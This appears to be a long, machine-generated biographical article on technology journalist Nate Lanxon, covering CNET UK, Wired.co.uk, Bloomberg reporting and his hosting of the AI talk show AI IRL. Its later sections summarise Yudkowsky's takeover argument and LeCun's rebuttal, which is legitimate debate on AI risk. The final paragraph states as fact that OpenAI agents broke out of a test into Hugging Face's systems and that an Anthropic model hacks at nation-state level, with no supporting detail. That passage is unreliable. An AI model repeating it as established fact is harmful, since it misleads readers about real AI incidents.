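# Nate Lanxon: career in British technology journalism and at Bloomberg, and his work on AI

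## CNET UK and Wired.co.uk, to 2014

Nate Lanxon is a British technology journalist, editor and presenter who works for Bloomberg News in London. He started out reviewing MP3 players. According to his Bloomberg Media staff profile, *Nate Lanxon*, he has written and spoken about technology for almost two decades, and as an editor he helps shape coverage of everything from consumer products to advanced AI. He has questioned people in the AI field in front of a general audience, as co-host of the Bloomberg talk show AI IRL from 2023 and as moderator of a 2024 public session with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, on whether AI will lead to humanity's end.

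### CNET UK

CNET UK ran CNET.co.uk, the British site of the American technology news and reviews publisher CNET. Lanxon joined after entering a competition for tickets to the Consumer Electronics Show, a trade fair held in Las Vegas each January. He submitted a video of himself reviewing a mobile phone, and the judges liked it so much that they offered him a job as MP3 and digital music reviewer. The trade-press notice of his arrival, *CNET.co.uk makes senior editorial appointments*, also covers two more experienced recruits. Jason Jenkins came from the gadget magazine T3 to be reviews editor, and Ian Morris, who had worked on BBC websites for programmes such as *Top Gear* and *Crimewatch*, became TV editor. Morris later co-hosted an independent podcast, Tech's Message, with Lanxon.

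A video was a good thing to send CNET UK at the time. Andrews reported in *Industry Moves* that its managing director, Tom Bureau, had led a relocation meant to add a new focus on video before he quit in June 2007. The exact date of Lanxon's hiring is uncertain, but the most likely guess is the winter of 2007–08 or the one before. Competitions for tickets to a January show tend to run in the months before it, and he seems to have been writing for CNET by June 2008.

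Lanxon rose from reviewer to senior editor. His website lists the post as "Senior Editor at CNET.com", the address of the American parent site, while *Bloomberg Media hires senior editor in London* (Roush, 2014) mentions "senior roles at CNET UK". The two probably describe the same job, and CNET UK fits better with everything else about these years.

One article from the period, a retrospective on dotcom failures, reached well beyond CNET's own readers. In June 2008 a user of the technology forum Slashdot, NotableCathy, recommended it in a post titled *The Greatest Defunct Websites and Dotcom Disasters*, which set off a long thread. One reader posted a list of the article's entries, which gave each defunct company's dates and, in most cases, named an existing business that had since made the same idea work. The grocery deliverer Webvan was listed as a precursor to Tesco's online shop, Nupedia,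 an encyclopedia that relied on expert reviewers, as a precursor to Wikipedia, and JenniCam, a young woman's round-the-clock webcam, as a precursor to the live-streaming site Justin.tv. The list gave no successor for Beenz, an online currency whose founder had expected it to replace all others.

Commenters argued over the article's verdict on Webvan, which pointed out that none of the company's senior executives or investors had experience in the supermarket trade. One commenter, who had held Webvan shares until they were worthless, replied that such experience would have been useless because Webvan was really a distribution company. It employed one of the main architects of Walmart's inventory system, the commenter said, and ran out of funding just before it could start delivering goods other than groceries. Another commenter argued that Webvan still had a supermarket's problems, because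 a grocer can't hold unsold tomatoes or send them back the way a bookseller can with books.

The Slashdot thread gives no byline for the article, but there is fairly strong indirect evidence that Lanxon wrote it. HowStuffWorks' *10 Tech Companies That Totally Imploded* cites "Lanxon" for its account of Webvan's last days, when the stock fell to 6 cents, about 2,000 people lost their jobs and the company shut down in July 2001.

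Lanxon also hosted CNET UK's weekly podcast. CNET UK advertised it as a Friday show covering the week's technology news, new gadgets and listeners' questions, with a feature on one topic in more detail. After he left, he returned as one of the guests on the podcast's December 2017 review of the year, according to the podcast directory Chartable.

### Wired.co.uk and its podcast

By 2010 Lanxon was editor of Wired.co.uk, the website of Condé Nast's British edition of *Wired* magazine. The site had its own news staff. Lanxon described the magazine as a monthly built on features and the website as an hour-by-hour news outlet. The site covered technology, culture and politics in a light tone. Screenshots accompanying It's Nice That's *We interview the editor of Wired.co.uk about the game-changing redesign* (2014) show one version of the homepage led by an obituary for the geckos that Russia had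 sent into space to mate, as well as stories about 4chan users building a rival to Skype and a *Star Wars* short from Disney.

Lanxon launched the site's weekly podcast in 2010 and presented and produced it until 2014. In a 2012 interview, he explained how the podcast worked. By then it had reached 95 episodes and 20,000 to 30,000 downloads a week.

Lanxon acknowledged that the audience figures were partly guesswork. Wired.co.uk had only its server logs, which recorded downloads but not whether anyone listened to all or any of an episode. Someone who downloaded four episodes in an evening counted four times. The show therefore probably had fewer weekly listeners than downloads, but nobody at the site knew by how much. Lanxon said that the listeners were of all ages, that many were in America and that some were in government, though he did not explain how he knew about the last group. He hoped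 for better figures after a planned move to SoundCloud. He was comfortable relying on an outside company because, although Condé Nast could have built its own system, he thought a specialist firm would build a better one faster.

Lanxon modelled the podcast on *Top Gear*, the BBC motoring programme, which car enthusiasts and many people with no interest in cars both enjoy, for different reasons. He wanted a similarly mixed audience. Someone who would never choose a science programme might still listen to science news if the conversation around it was enjoyable. This was his clearest statement in those years of whom he was addressing and why, and he would have much the same job to do with AI a decade later.

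The team recorded a first episode but decided it was bad and never released it, so the published series begins at episode two. Lanxon kept a copy and said they had learned a lot from it. In the early episodes the presenters discussed every story beforehand and tried out their questions, so each knew what the others would answer, and the result sounded artificial. They gradually cut their preparation back to notes. By 2012 Lanxon usually presented with the associate editor Olivia Solon and one of two reporters, Ian Steadman or Liat Clark. They chose from the week's stories on the site and put some facts and figures for each into a shared document. They recorded without rehearsing, and Lanxon said that when one of them sounded surprised, the surprise was real.

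Whoever was in charge of a story wrote its main points in the short notes, so the others could ask about it on air and be fairly sure of getting an answer. Their spontaneous conversation drew on reporting the site had already done. The presenters recorded standing up because they found it made them livelier, and Lanxon seldom cut more than a minute from the finished take.

The studio was a storeroom belonging to *Easy Living*, another Condé Nast title, and it held leftovers from features on home improvement. Carpet samples and soft furnishings lined the walls and absorbed the sound, and Lanxon thought they worked as well as anything a proper studio could offer. The equipment, a Behringer mixing desk, four microphones on stands and some cables, cost about £350. He edited on his own laptop.

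The £350 came to less than £4 for each of the 95 episodes, which Lanxon contrasted with podcast studios he had visited that cost $1 million. His figure leaves out wages. Each episode took about five hours from running order to publication, three of them his own, and earlier ones had taken much longer. At five hours each, 95 episodes would take 475 hours, on top of the reporting that supplied the stories. The show was cheap because Condé Nast was already paying the people who made it. Leaving out wages doesn't undermine his advice to other journalists, which was to spend little and to treat a failed first attempt as useful. He also warned them that criticism of a podcast feels more personal than criticism of an article, because listeners judge the presenter's voice as well as the words.

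The podcast reached number one in the UK iTunes podcast chart, according to a post by Lanxon on Twitter. That put it ahead of competitors with far more money, though a chart position is little indication of audience size.

### Awards, television and the robot test

The editorship brought Lanxon some notice outside technology journalism. In 2011 he appeared as an expert judge in one episode of *The Apprentice*, the BBC's business contest, in a series in which candidates made mobile apps. Roush noted that Lanxon was also a regular commentator on the BBC and Sky News by the time he left Condé Nast.

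The British Society of Magazine Editors shortlisted Lanxon for its awards more than once, though nobody credits him with a win. He says in his biography that he was shortlisted twice, but other accounts list him as a nominee for Editor of the Year in 2010, 2011 and 2013. He may have written that line before the third nomination and left it unchanged when he updated the rest of the biography much later.

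In September 2014 he spoke to It's Nice That, a design publication, about a new homepage for Wired.co.uk. By then his job included the editorial side of product development as well as the daily running of the site. The old homepage had a fixed layout that didn't match the article pages, which adjusted to any screen. Lanxon accepted that homepages mattered less every year, as readers came straight to articles from social media and more of them used phones, so he used the redesign to consider what purpose a homepage would still serve. The team looked at apps more than at other websites. They tested designs on users and found in anonymised data that people engaged more with pictures, so they made pictures dominant on the new page, which scrolled endlessly. Advertisers were to get new kinds of space, and Lanxon wanted the distinction between commercial and editorial slots to stay clear and honest.

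Asked what he looked for in a good site, he told writers to ask themselves whether a robot would be able to write what they write in five years' time and, if so, why they were still doing it. "Aim for things a robot can't do easily," he said, meaning opinion and a nuanced view of a subject, in a voice that readers could recognise. His reasoning was as much commercial as literary, because unless a publication has exclusives or data that nobody else has, a reader's best reason to pay for it is access to a particular writer's view.

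He offered this as career advice and made no claim about how machines would learn to write. His deadline was a little early, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eight years after the interview. He was right to worry about routine copy, which did turn out to be easy for a machine to produce. Opinion writing looks less secure as a refuge, because later language models can also produce opinion in a chosen voice. The other half of his argument has held up better. Readers who pay for a specific person's judgement want to know that the person exists and has a record, which fluent text alone cannot show.

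### Ars Technica UK

In that interview, Lanxon named the American sites Re/code, The Verge and Ars Technica as his favourites. He disclosed that Condé Nast also published Ars Technica, which Ken Fisher founded in 1998 for readers he called "alpha geeks". The site had already run Lanxon's interview with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in September 2013.

In October 2014 Condé Nast announced a British edition of Ars Technica, to launch online the following spring. Accounts of Lanxon's role differ. Some reports of the announcement named him editor-in-chief, and Lanxon lists "Editor-in-Chief of Ars Technica UK" among his former roles. According to InPublishing's *Ars Technica to Debut in Britain*, he would oversee editorial while remaining editor of Wired.co.uk, and a dedicated editor would report to him. That article gives the title of editor-in-chief only to Fisher, who would manage the brand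 and its strategy from the American side.

Lanxon held the Ars Technica post, whatever its title, for a few months at most and left before the UK site launched. On 19 December 2014 Roush reported that Bloomberg had hired him to start in London in February, and described him as most recently the editor of Wired.co.uk, without mentioning Ars Technica. Condé Nast then gave the work to Sebastian Anthony, formerly of the technology site ExtremeTech. According to InPublishing's *Ars Technica Signings Announced*, Anthony was to lead all UK editorial as senior editor from 2 February and report to the business director, S.I. Newhouse IV, so Condé Nast seems to have dropped the supervising role designed for Lanxon when he left.

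Anthony oversaw the launch. Digiday's *Conde Nast's Ars Technica struggles in UK expansion* reported two years later that the publisher was winding down the British operation, from six full-time editorial staff to one person and some freelancers.

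## Reporter and technology editor at Bloomberg, from 2015

Lanxon's first job at Bloomberg involved running a website more than reporting. In December 2014, the company hired him for a senior editorial role at Bloomberg Business, the new site it was about to create by relaunching Bloomberg.com and Businessweek.com. According to Talking Biz News, he would also lead the daily development of technology, science and media content for the region across all of Bloomberg Media's outlets, including the web, television, radio, print magazines and live events. He started in February 2015 and reported to Ben Clissitt, who had become director of digital content the previous October.

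Bloomberg also wanted him to be its "digital change agent", working with the editorial and commercial teams on its digital products. Newsrooms usually keep journalists at some distance from advertising sales staff so that advertisers can't influence coverage. Lanxon had already worked close to that boundary on the Wired.co.uk redesign. At Bloomberg he was to work with commercial colleagues on product design, and the announcement gave them no role in choosing stories.

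Lanxon lists "Head of Digital Editorial for Bloomberg.com in EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) among his former roles, without dates. This may be a reworded title for the job Bloomberg hired him for, or a promotion soon afterwards. He was writing news by 22 February 2016, when the Japan Times ran his report on Samsung's launch of the Galaxy S7 phone and virtual reality hardware.

### Signed reporting

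Bloomberg sells its stories to other news outlets, and their archives hold a good sample of what Lanxon wrote between 2016 and 2021. The sample is far from complete because each outlet takes only the stories it wants, and some leave out the writers' names. NDTV's *Nate Lanxon Bloomberg*, the Indian broadcaster's list of his articles, is weighted towards phones and watches, partly because NDTV ran many of the articles on its gadget site.

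Some of this work resembled what he had done at CNET UK, such as his comparisons of Samsung's new phones with Apple's in 2018 and 2019. He also wrote about technology companies in trouble with governments. In May 2019 he and Thomas Seal reported on how American restrictions on Huawei, the world's largest maker of networking gear, threatened to slow the spread of 5G. That November he and Amy Thomson covered London's second ban on Uber, which came after drivers had used weaknesses in the app to fake their identities in thousands of rides. In July 2020 he found British technology executives less anxious about Brexit than before, because they had learned during the pandemic that business could continue with everyone working from home.

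Lanxon and Jing Cao wrote about student workers on the iPhone X after the *Financial Times* reported on 21 November 2017 that 3,000 students from a vocational school had gone to work at a factory run by Foxconn, Apple's main supplier in Asia. Six of the students told the paper that they routinely worked 11-hour days, which is illegal overtime for student interns in China. Cao and Lanxon added responses from both companies. Apple said it had found interns working overtime during an audit and had taken prompt action. Foxconn admitted breaking its own limit of 40 hours a week. NWAonline ran their report without their names as *High schoolers work overtime on iPhone*.

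Both companies said the work was voluntary. Cao and Lanxon also included the *Financial Times*'s report that the students needed the three-month placement to graduate, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. They quoted Li Qiang of China Labor Watch, an advocacy group in New York, who said Apple had known for a couple of weeks and could have stopped the long hours and night shifts sooner. The rest of the story was about business. The iPhone X had gone on sale almost two months after the iPhone 8, and the delay had helped cut quarterly profit by 39 percent at Hon Hai, the Foxconn company that ran the factory. The *Financial Times* did the reporting on the students, and Bloomberg's story was a quick and useful follow-up.

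In May 2018, Lanxon and Dina Bass wrote an article about why people who once loved Skype now complained about it. Microsoft had bought the internet calling service in 2011 for $8.5 billion. In the version that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Don’t Skype me* (2018), they attributed the complaints to Microsoft's decision to rebuild Skype for companies. Companies want strong security, search and the ability to hold very large meetings, while people calling their families want something simple with a clear line. Microsoft kept two separate apps but built both on the same technology, with office workers in mind, which made the consumer app more complex too.

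Bass and Lanxon gave Microsoft's side a fair amount of space. General Electric had rolled out the business version to 220,000 employees, and in a survey of 6,259 office workers by the research firm Forrester, 28 percent used it for conferencing, against 21 percent for Cisco's products. Microsoft's business strategy was therefore working. The evidence that ordinary users were leaving was weaker. Microsoft had published no user figure since 2016, when it gave 300 million. Two anonymous former employees said that as late as 2017 they had never heard a higher number inside the company, and described panic that it was falling. Their account is consistent with a service that was shrinking or one that had only stopped growing. Bass and Lanxon otherwise relied on bad app-store reviews, analysts and public complaints, including a tweet by the technology investor Om Malik that called Skype "a turd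 of the highest quality".

Malik (2018), in *Skype interrupted*, discussed the article a few days later and repeated the insult. He blamed a series of mergers and managers for turning a small, independent product into the opposite of what he had loved. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it would close Skype, and Thurrott's *Throwback* called the closure both inevitable and avoidable. The closure makes the 2018 article look perceptive, though it doesn't prove that the focus on companies was the cause. Bass and Lanxon had also pointed to another cause, competition from WhatsApp, which had been gaining hundreds of millions of users while Microsoft was shutting down its own Messenger. By 2018 WhatsApp had 1.5 billion users and was adding Skype's main features.

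By 2021 Lanxon was also writing explainers. In June that year, he explained how a cascade of failures had turned what Fastly called a "service configuration" problem into a global outage that took major websites offline. Fastly keeps copies of other companies' web pages on servers close to their readers so that the pages load quickly. When its network fails, many unrelated sites fail with it.

That September he wrote about the metaverse, a harder subject because nobody had built it yet. *Welcome to the Metaverse* (Lanxon, 2021) defined it as a virtual world that blended parts of existing technologies, from video-conferencing and games such as Minecraft to cryptocurrencies and email. Lanxon admitted at once that how the pieces would fit together was "a work in progress", then turned to why investors and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg saw money in it. His definition is a list of components, which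 was probably the best anyone could do a month before Facebook renamed itself Meta.

### A story about AI in 2019

Only one of the signed stories in these archives is mainly about AI. In it, Lanxon reported Facebook's explanation of why its AI had missed the video of a gunman's attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The gunman broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, but people could still find it on the site more than a month later. Neil Potts, Facebook's public policy director, gave the explanation to a committee of British MPs on 24 April.

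Potts told the committee that the gunman had filmed from a camera on his helmet, and that this first-person view had made the video harder for automatic systems to recognise. Lanxon explained in NDTV's *Facebook Says First-Person Christchurch Video Foiled AI System* that Facebook trained its systems on many thousands of examples of the text or video it wanted them to detect. Such systems do well on material resembling their examples but can fail on something that any human viewer would recognise immediately. Few real attacks had been filmed from the attacker's viewpoint, so the systems had little to learn from.

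The explanation came from a Facebook executive, who had a reason to present the failure as a technical surprise. Lanxon contrasted it with what Facebook and YouTube executives had told American congressional hearings over the previous two years, which was that they were investing heavily in AI that would block violent videos before anyone saw them. He also reported that Yvette Cooper, who chaired the committee, told Potts at the hearing that social media companies removed illegal material without reporting it to the police.

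Other outlets picked up the story. Engadget's *Facebook's AI missed Christchurch shooting videos filmed in first-person* (2019) credited Bloomberg with reporting that the AI was not equipped to recognise the videos. Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019) ran the same report without a byline, and only NDTV's copy identifies it as Lanxon's.

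Stories like that one make it risky to count his articles on AI from bylines. The latest piece on his Fortune author page is the metaverse explainer of September 2021, and the other two archives stop earlier. ChatGPT came out fourteen months after that piece, so the archives don't show how much he wrote about AI once it had become a common subject.

### Technology editor

Lanxon's move from reporting to editing also makes his later work harder to trace. A reporter's name appears on the story, but readers seldom learn which stories an editor chose to pursue, sent back for stronger evidence or reworked. One editor can affect many stories. Roush (2026), in *Wagner named Big Tech team leader at Bloomberg*, reports that Kurt Wagner was to oversee the reporters covering Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and more.

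Lanxon has used several titles for his editing work. His website and Bloomberg staff profile list him as technology editor at Bloomberg News in London. The Acast page for his independent podcast, *Tech's Message*, describes him as global editorial lead for technology and gaming at Bloomberg Originals, the video brand that Bloomberg launched in February 2023. His speaker biography for the World Governments Summit lists him as "Global Technology Editor" and as an editor and head of technology editorial for Bloomberg Originals.

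These biographies are undated, but all mention his co-hosting AI IRL, so their current versions must date from 2023 or later. His website and the podcast page list more than 15 years in the field, the summit biography lists "close to 20", and Bloomberg's profile lists "almost two decades". Since he began at CNET UK around 2007, the last two are probably more recent. He most likely edited technology news and directed technology coverage for Bloomberg's video brand at the same time.

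It is unclear whether he still does both. He is probably still technology editor in London, the title Bloomberg itself uses, but no dated source from 2025 or 2026 confirms it. "Global Technology Editor" may also make the post sound more senior than it is, since in July 2026 the managing editor for Bloomberg's coverage of big tech, AI and startups was Sarah Frier, who announced Wagner's promotion to the staff.

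Lanxon also wrote and presented *Technically Speaking*, a series of short explainers. He describes it as a show for QuickTake, an earlier Bloomberg video brand, so he may have started it before Bloomberg Originals existed. His biographies don't name any episodes, and it is unclear whether he used the series to explain AI.

### Tech's Message

Outside Bloomberg, Lanxon founded the podcast Tech's Message in 2015, the year after he stopped presenting Wired.co.uk's podcast. He co-hosts it with Morris, a former CNET UK colleague. Lanxon produces and edits the show and owns the copyright. In 2017 the Webby Awards, which honour work made for the internet, shortlisted it for best technology podcast.

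For most of the podcast's run, the two presenters spent about half an hour on two or three technology stories that affected people in Britain. MyPodcastData's *Tech's Message* has the notes for several weeks of 2020, when the subjects included PayPal's new charge for inactive accounts and an old television that had disrupted a Welsh village's broadband for 18 months. Listeners who paid through Patreon got a longer version without adverts and could hear the recording live. Lanxon told listeners that the adverts in the free version were not endorsements and pointed them to his advertising policy.

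Lanxon sometimes used his Bloomberg work on the show. The longer version of Lanxon and Morris's *Tech's Message Episode 253* included a discussion of what the metaverse was and wasn't, based on Lanxon's explainer.

Lanxon and Morris covered AI as they did any other consumer story. In September 2020 they discussed a plan to put robots in British care homes to reduce loneliness. In March 2023, in *CheatGPT*, Lanxon and Morris (2023) discussed a report that the government might let pupils use ChatGPT for GCSE and A-level exams, and whether coursework could survive. AI had become a frequent topic by the end of that year. Six of the nine episodes from 22 October to Christmas Day had an item on it in either the free or the paid version, according to the notes in Play Podcasts' *Tech's Message*.

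Most of those items concerned how people in Britain were using AI, or wanted to use it. One was about Bedfordshire Police using it to save time on paperwork. The hosts linked to the official register entry for a company's directors, so they seem to have looked into who was behind the software. Another covered a plan to let police run face recognition searches on 50 million driving licence holders, with a link to an article about Robert Williams, who was suing the Detroit police over facial recognition. They also discussed Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, on the threats and potential of AI, and a British court's ruling that an AI machine could not be an inventor. The notes give subjects and links, so they indicate what interested the two men but not what they concluded.

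Lanxon and Morris then took nine months off. When they returned on 15 September 2024, each free episode covered the history of one familiar technology, starting with webcams, and the weekly news was kept for paying listeners. The show reached number 75 in Apple's British technology chart two days later. The ten episodes after the break covered subjects such as hard disks, Bluetooth, DVDs and the dread of missed calls from unknown numbers, and one revisited a list of the ten best off switches that Morris had written for CNET in 2007. None was about AI, though the paid news discussion may well have continued to cover it. The last episode, on dongles, came out on 1 December 2024, and they had released no more by spring 2026. Podstatus' *Tech's Message* lists 336 episodes in total, including the unnumbered extras.

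## AI on television and on stage, from 2023

Bloomberg Media launched Bloomberg Originals on 1 February 2023 with a slate that included AI IRL ("in real life"), a show about AI that would start in April with Lanxon and the Bloomberg reporter Jackie Davalos as hosts. According to Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Originals Launches as New Brand for Exclusive, Premium Video Programming* (2023), they would cover AI in medicine, crime, art and warfare, and bring viewers "those at the forefront of this technology and the most persuasive critics". AI IRL was to be mostly conversation, while a series by the mathematician Hannah Fry on the same slate also covered AI, with field visits and explainers.

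### The programme

AI IRL was a television talk show. The free streaming service Tubi classes it as one and gives running times of 24 or 25 minutes (*AI IRL*, 2023), and Apple TV also lists it as television (*AI IRL*, 2023). Bloomberg showed its Originals in some evening and weekend slots on Bloomberg TV and streamed them on its website and on apps for internet-connected televisions. It planned "companion podcasts" for the Originals brand but didn't announce one for AI IRL. An audio edition may have existed, though none of the show's listings mentions one.

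In a typical first-season episode, Lanxon and Davalos discussed one subject with three guests. Each guest had about eight minutes, including introductions and the hosts' questions, which is enough for a position and perhaps one challenge to it. A few guests, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, had an episode to themselves. Lanxon had chatted with colleagues on Wired.co.uk's podcast about stories their site had reported, but on this show he questioned specialists, many of whom had a company, a book or a cause to promote.

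Sources differ on how many episodes the first season of *AI IRL* had. TheTVDB, a television database, lists 13 in the first season and 12 in the second, while Wikipedia gives 12 for the first. Thirteen is almost certainly right, because Episode Calendar has a separate date and description for each episode, from 19 April to 19 July 2023. The lower number may come from a blurb that called the show a "12-episode series", which Bloomberg probably wrote before the season was finished.

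The second season of *AI IRL* began on 4 October 2023 and ended that December, according to TV Guide. If the show stayed weekly, the finale aired on 20 December. TheTVDB credits the hosts only up to 6 December, but its credits cover just 14 of the 25 episodes, so they don't reliably show when the season ended. There is no sign of a third season. Lanxon still described himself as a co-host in his biography for the World Governments Summit in February 2024.

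### Guests and subjects

The first episode asked whether machines could become sentient. One guest was Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who had gone public with his concern that one of the company's chatbots already was. Lemoine said that going public had started conversations about regulation and led to more transparency, which could be true even if he was wrong about the chatbot. The child psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that the way babies and young children interact with the world offers a blueprint for AI. Yann LeCun put forward a similar idea in Dubai the following year.

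The guests on the warfare episode were Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defence company Anduril; Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; and the activist and writer Brett Wilkins. This was roughly the mix Bloomberg had advertised, with builders in the majority. The guests on the regulation episode were Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman; Brittan Heller, a specialist in technology and democracy; and James Cham, a venture capitalist at Bloomberg Beta, an investment fund backed by the hosts' employer.

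Bloomberg promoted company leaders' appearances less critically. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Joelle Pineau, head of Meta AI, appeared on the show to give "an insider's account" of their work, and Bloomberg advertised no critic alongside them. That October the guest was Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who had become Meta's president of global affairs. Episode Calendar's *AI IRL* describes him as leading the effort to convince the world that Meta was doing the right thing on AI. If so, the hosts' questions matter more than usual, but no transcript of the interview seems to be available.

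The season opened with an episode on disinformation. According to its description, AI had equal potential to spread falsehoods and to fight them. The Clegg interview followed, and a week later the hosts asked whether the 2024 elections would be safe from AI. Later episodes compared the United States with China and covered jobs, medicine, teaching, Hollywood, music, climate and religion. On jobs, Bloomberg told viewers that AI was affecting almost every line of work but that it was "probably not all doom and gloom". An episode on AI companions included Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, and an executive from the cryonics company Alcor.

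These descriptions are better evidence of what Bloomberg planned than of what viewers saw. Tubi lists the futurist Jason Silva as a guest in the first season's finale, about the next hundred years, while Episode Calendar lists Kevin Kelly instead, probably because a guest dropped out.

### Two meanings of alignment

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. It is hard because developers rarely write a modern system's goals as instructions. Instead, they train it on examples or reward it for answers that look right, and it may learn something that only resembles what they wanted.

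On 28 June 2023, AI IRL ran an episode called "The Alignment Problem", which was also the title of a book by one of the guests, Brian Christian. The other guests were Renee Cummings, a criminologist who works on AI ethics, and Alex Hanna, who led research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Bloomberg billed the discussion mainly around bias, and asked whether AI could avoid repeating and amplifying the prejudices of the people who made it. This is a real alignment problem, because a hiring system trained on a company's past decisions may learn, without anyone asking for it, to turn away the same kinds of people the company used to turn away.

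The next episode, on 12 July, was about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Its only guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has worked on alignment since 2001. Both episodes dealt with a machine that has learned the wrong thing, but Yudkowsky was concerned with one too capable for anyone to correct afterwards.

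### Yudkowsky on AI IRL

According to TheTVDB's summary, Yudkowsky argued that AI is a grave threat to civilisation, that humanity has a slim chance of surviving it, and that countries urgently need to cooperate to crack down on bad actors. No recording or transcript of the episode appears to be available, so it is unclear what Lanxon asked him or how hard either host pressed him. Bloomberg described him as "controversial", warning viewers that other experts disagreed.

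He set out the reasoning behind those conclusions in a six-minute talk at the TED conference the same year. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* begins with his claim that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, because developers adjust enormous tables of numbers until the results improve. He predicted that companies that keep scaling up such systems will eventually produce one smarter than humanity. His "wild guess" was that this would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

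He thought that training by approval, in which people mark good answers with a thumbs up, would not produce a mind that still wanted good things in situations far from its training. He therefore expected the smarter system to want something people don't value, and to win any conflict. He could not say how it would win, for the same reason that he could not predict the moves a top chess program would use to beat you, though he could predict that it would win.

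Yudkowsky thought researchers could solve alignment if they had unlimited time and retries. But he expected an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous to differ in important ways from the weaker ones on which they had tested their methods. Those methods would therefore probably fail on the "first critical try", and nobody would survive to try again.

Most of the argument depends on that step, which is also the weakest. It requires a fairly sharp break between systems that are safe to study and systems that can kill everyone. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, engineers should be able to learn from serious but survivable failures. Yudkowsky answered that an idea that works on earlier systems can fail once the AI is smarter than its makers. That is possible, but in the talk he only asserted it and referred listeners to a longer essay for his reasons. It would justify a good deal of caution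 without making extinction the likely result.

The episode description also made his remedy sound milder than it was, because a crackdown on bad actors suggests that responsible companies could carry on. In the TED talk, he called for an international coalition to ban all large training runs, track sales of the chips and monitor every data centre. Its members would have to be willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed. He said he did not expect any of this to happen.

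### LeCun in Dubai

Seven months later Lanxon interviewed LeCun, who was on the opposite side. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks that underlie modern AI. He was the third senior figure from Meta whom Lanxon had interviewed in public in about nine months, after Pineau and Clegg.

They met at the World Governments Summit, an annual gathering of officials and executives in Dubai. World Governments Summit's *Will AI Lead Us to Our End?* (2024) lists the session in the main hall on 13 February, from 9.20 to 9.40 a.m. Under the published brief, the two men were to cover the possibility of a new era of prosperity as well as the end of humanity.

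The fullest account of the session, a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM in Gulf Today (2024), quotes none of Lanxon's questions. LeCun said AI would not take over the running of economic and social life any time soon. He said it was less cognitively sophisticated than cats and dogs and lacked the human mind's capacity to plan. He also wanted developers to build safer systems, since AI was becoming part of the infrastructure for communications and the internet.

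WAM's report probably attributed the organisers' words to LeCun in one passage. It said he described the technology as a double-edged sword and explored "genuine existential threats". The wording closely follows the session's published brief and doesn't sound like LeCun. In a TIME interview, recorded on 26 January and published on the day he met Lanxon, he defended his view that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "preposterous".

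Observer's *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024) quotes more of what LeCun told audiences in Dubai. He said a cat has about 800 million neurons and roughly 2,000 times as many connections between them. That makes 1.6 trillion connections, about the same as the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the largest language models. If a cat could remember, plan and understand its surroundings with a brain of that size and a language model couldn't, the model's problem was not that it was too small. LeCun may not have said this to Lanxon. World Governments Summit's *Dr. Yann LeCun* lists another session he had that morning, "AI: Lifeline or Landmine?", and Observer didn't specify which one it was quoting.

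He made his full case in the TIME interview. Language models learn from text, and he thought most human knowledge was never in text. He estimated that a large model trains on about 20 trillion bytes, while a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received some 50 times as much through the eyes, at 20 megabytes a second. His interviewer, Billy Perrigo, fairly objected that the text contains the history of human knowledge while the child mostly sees objects and rooms. Counting bytes also makes vision look richer than it is, because one second of a child's view is nearly identical to the next.

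Asked about extinction, LeCun said it was a fallacy that an intelligent system would want to take control. He argued that the desire to dominate comes from evolution in a social species, and that orangutans, which live mostly alone, don't have it. People would set an AI's goals and would have no reason to include domination. If somebody did build a bad AI, smarter and better ones would stop it, as the police stop criminals. He also expected progress to be slow and engineers to add safeguards as they went, so nobody would switch on a huge computer and lose the world to it a minute later.

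Perrigo replied that people with an urge to dominate do end up in power, and that the police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could freely download powerful AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. "And that's going well?" Perrigo asked. In his newsletter piece *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Perrigo added that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since a stupid one deployed badly can do enough harm. Lanxon may have raised similar objections on stage that day, but no record of this has surfaced.

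The weakest premise in LeCun's case is that people will set an AI's goals, because whether they can is the central question of alignment. An AI that did not want power might still resist its operators if they got in the way of another goal it had learned in training. LeCun later conceded part of this. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) covers a conversation in which he predicted that careful design would make AI as safe as jet airliners, but admitted that how to design the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem". His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, pointed out that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all.

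LeCun and Yudkowsky both expected AI to overtake human intelligence eventually, though LeCun's remarks about cats made their views sound further apart than they were. Yudkowsky thought this might need up to two more breakthroughs. LeCun thought it needed a new kind of system, which he said in 2025 could arrive within a decade. They disagreed mainly about whether people would still be in control once AI surpassed them, and AI's inability to plan in February 2024 couldn't settle that question.

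### The two arguments since 2024

LeCun's description of AI's abilities is now out of date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that by 2025 AI agents could complete software tasks that took programmers hours. By March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which took more planning than a cat is capable of.

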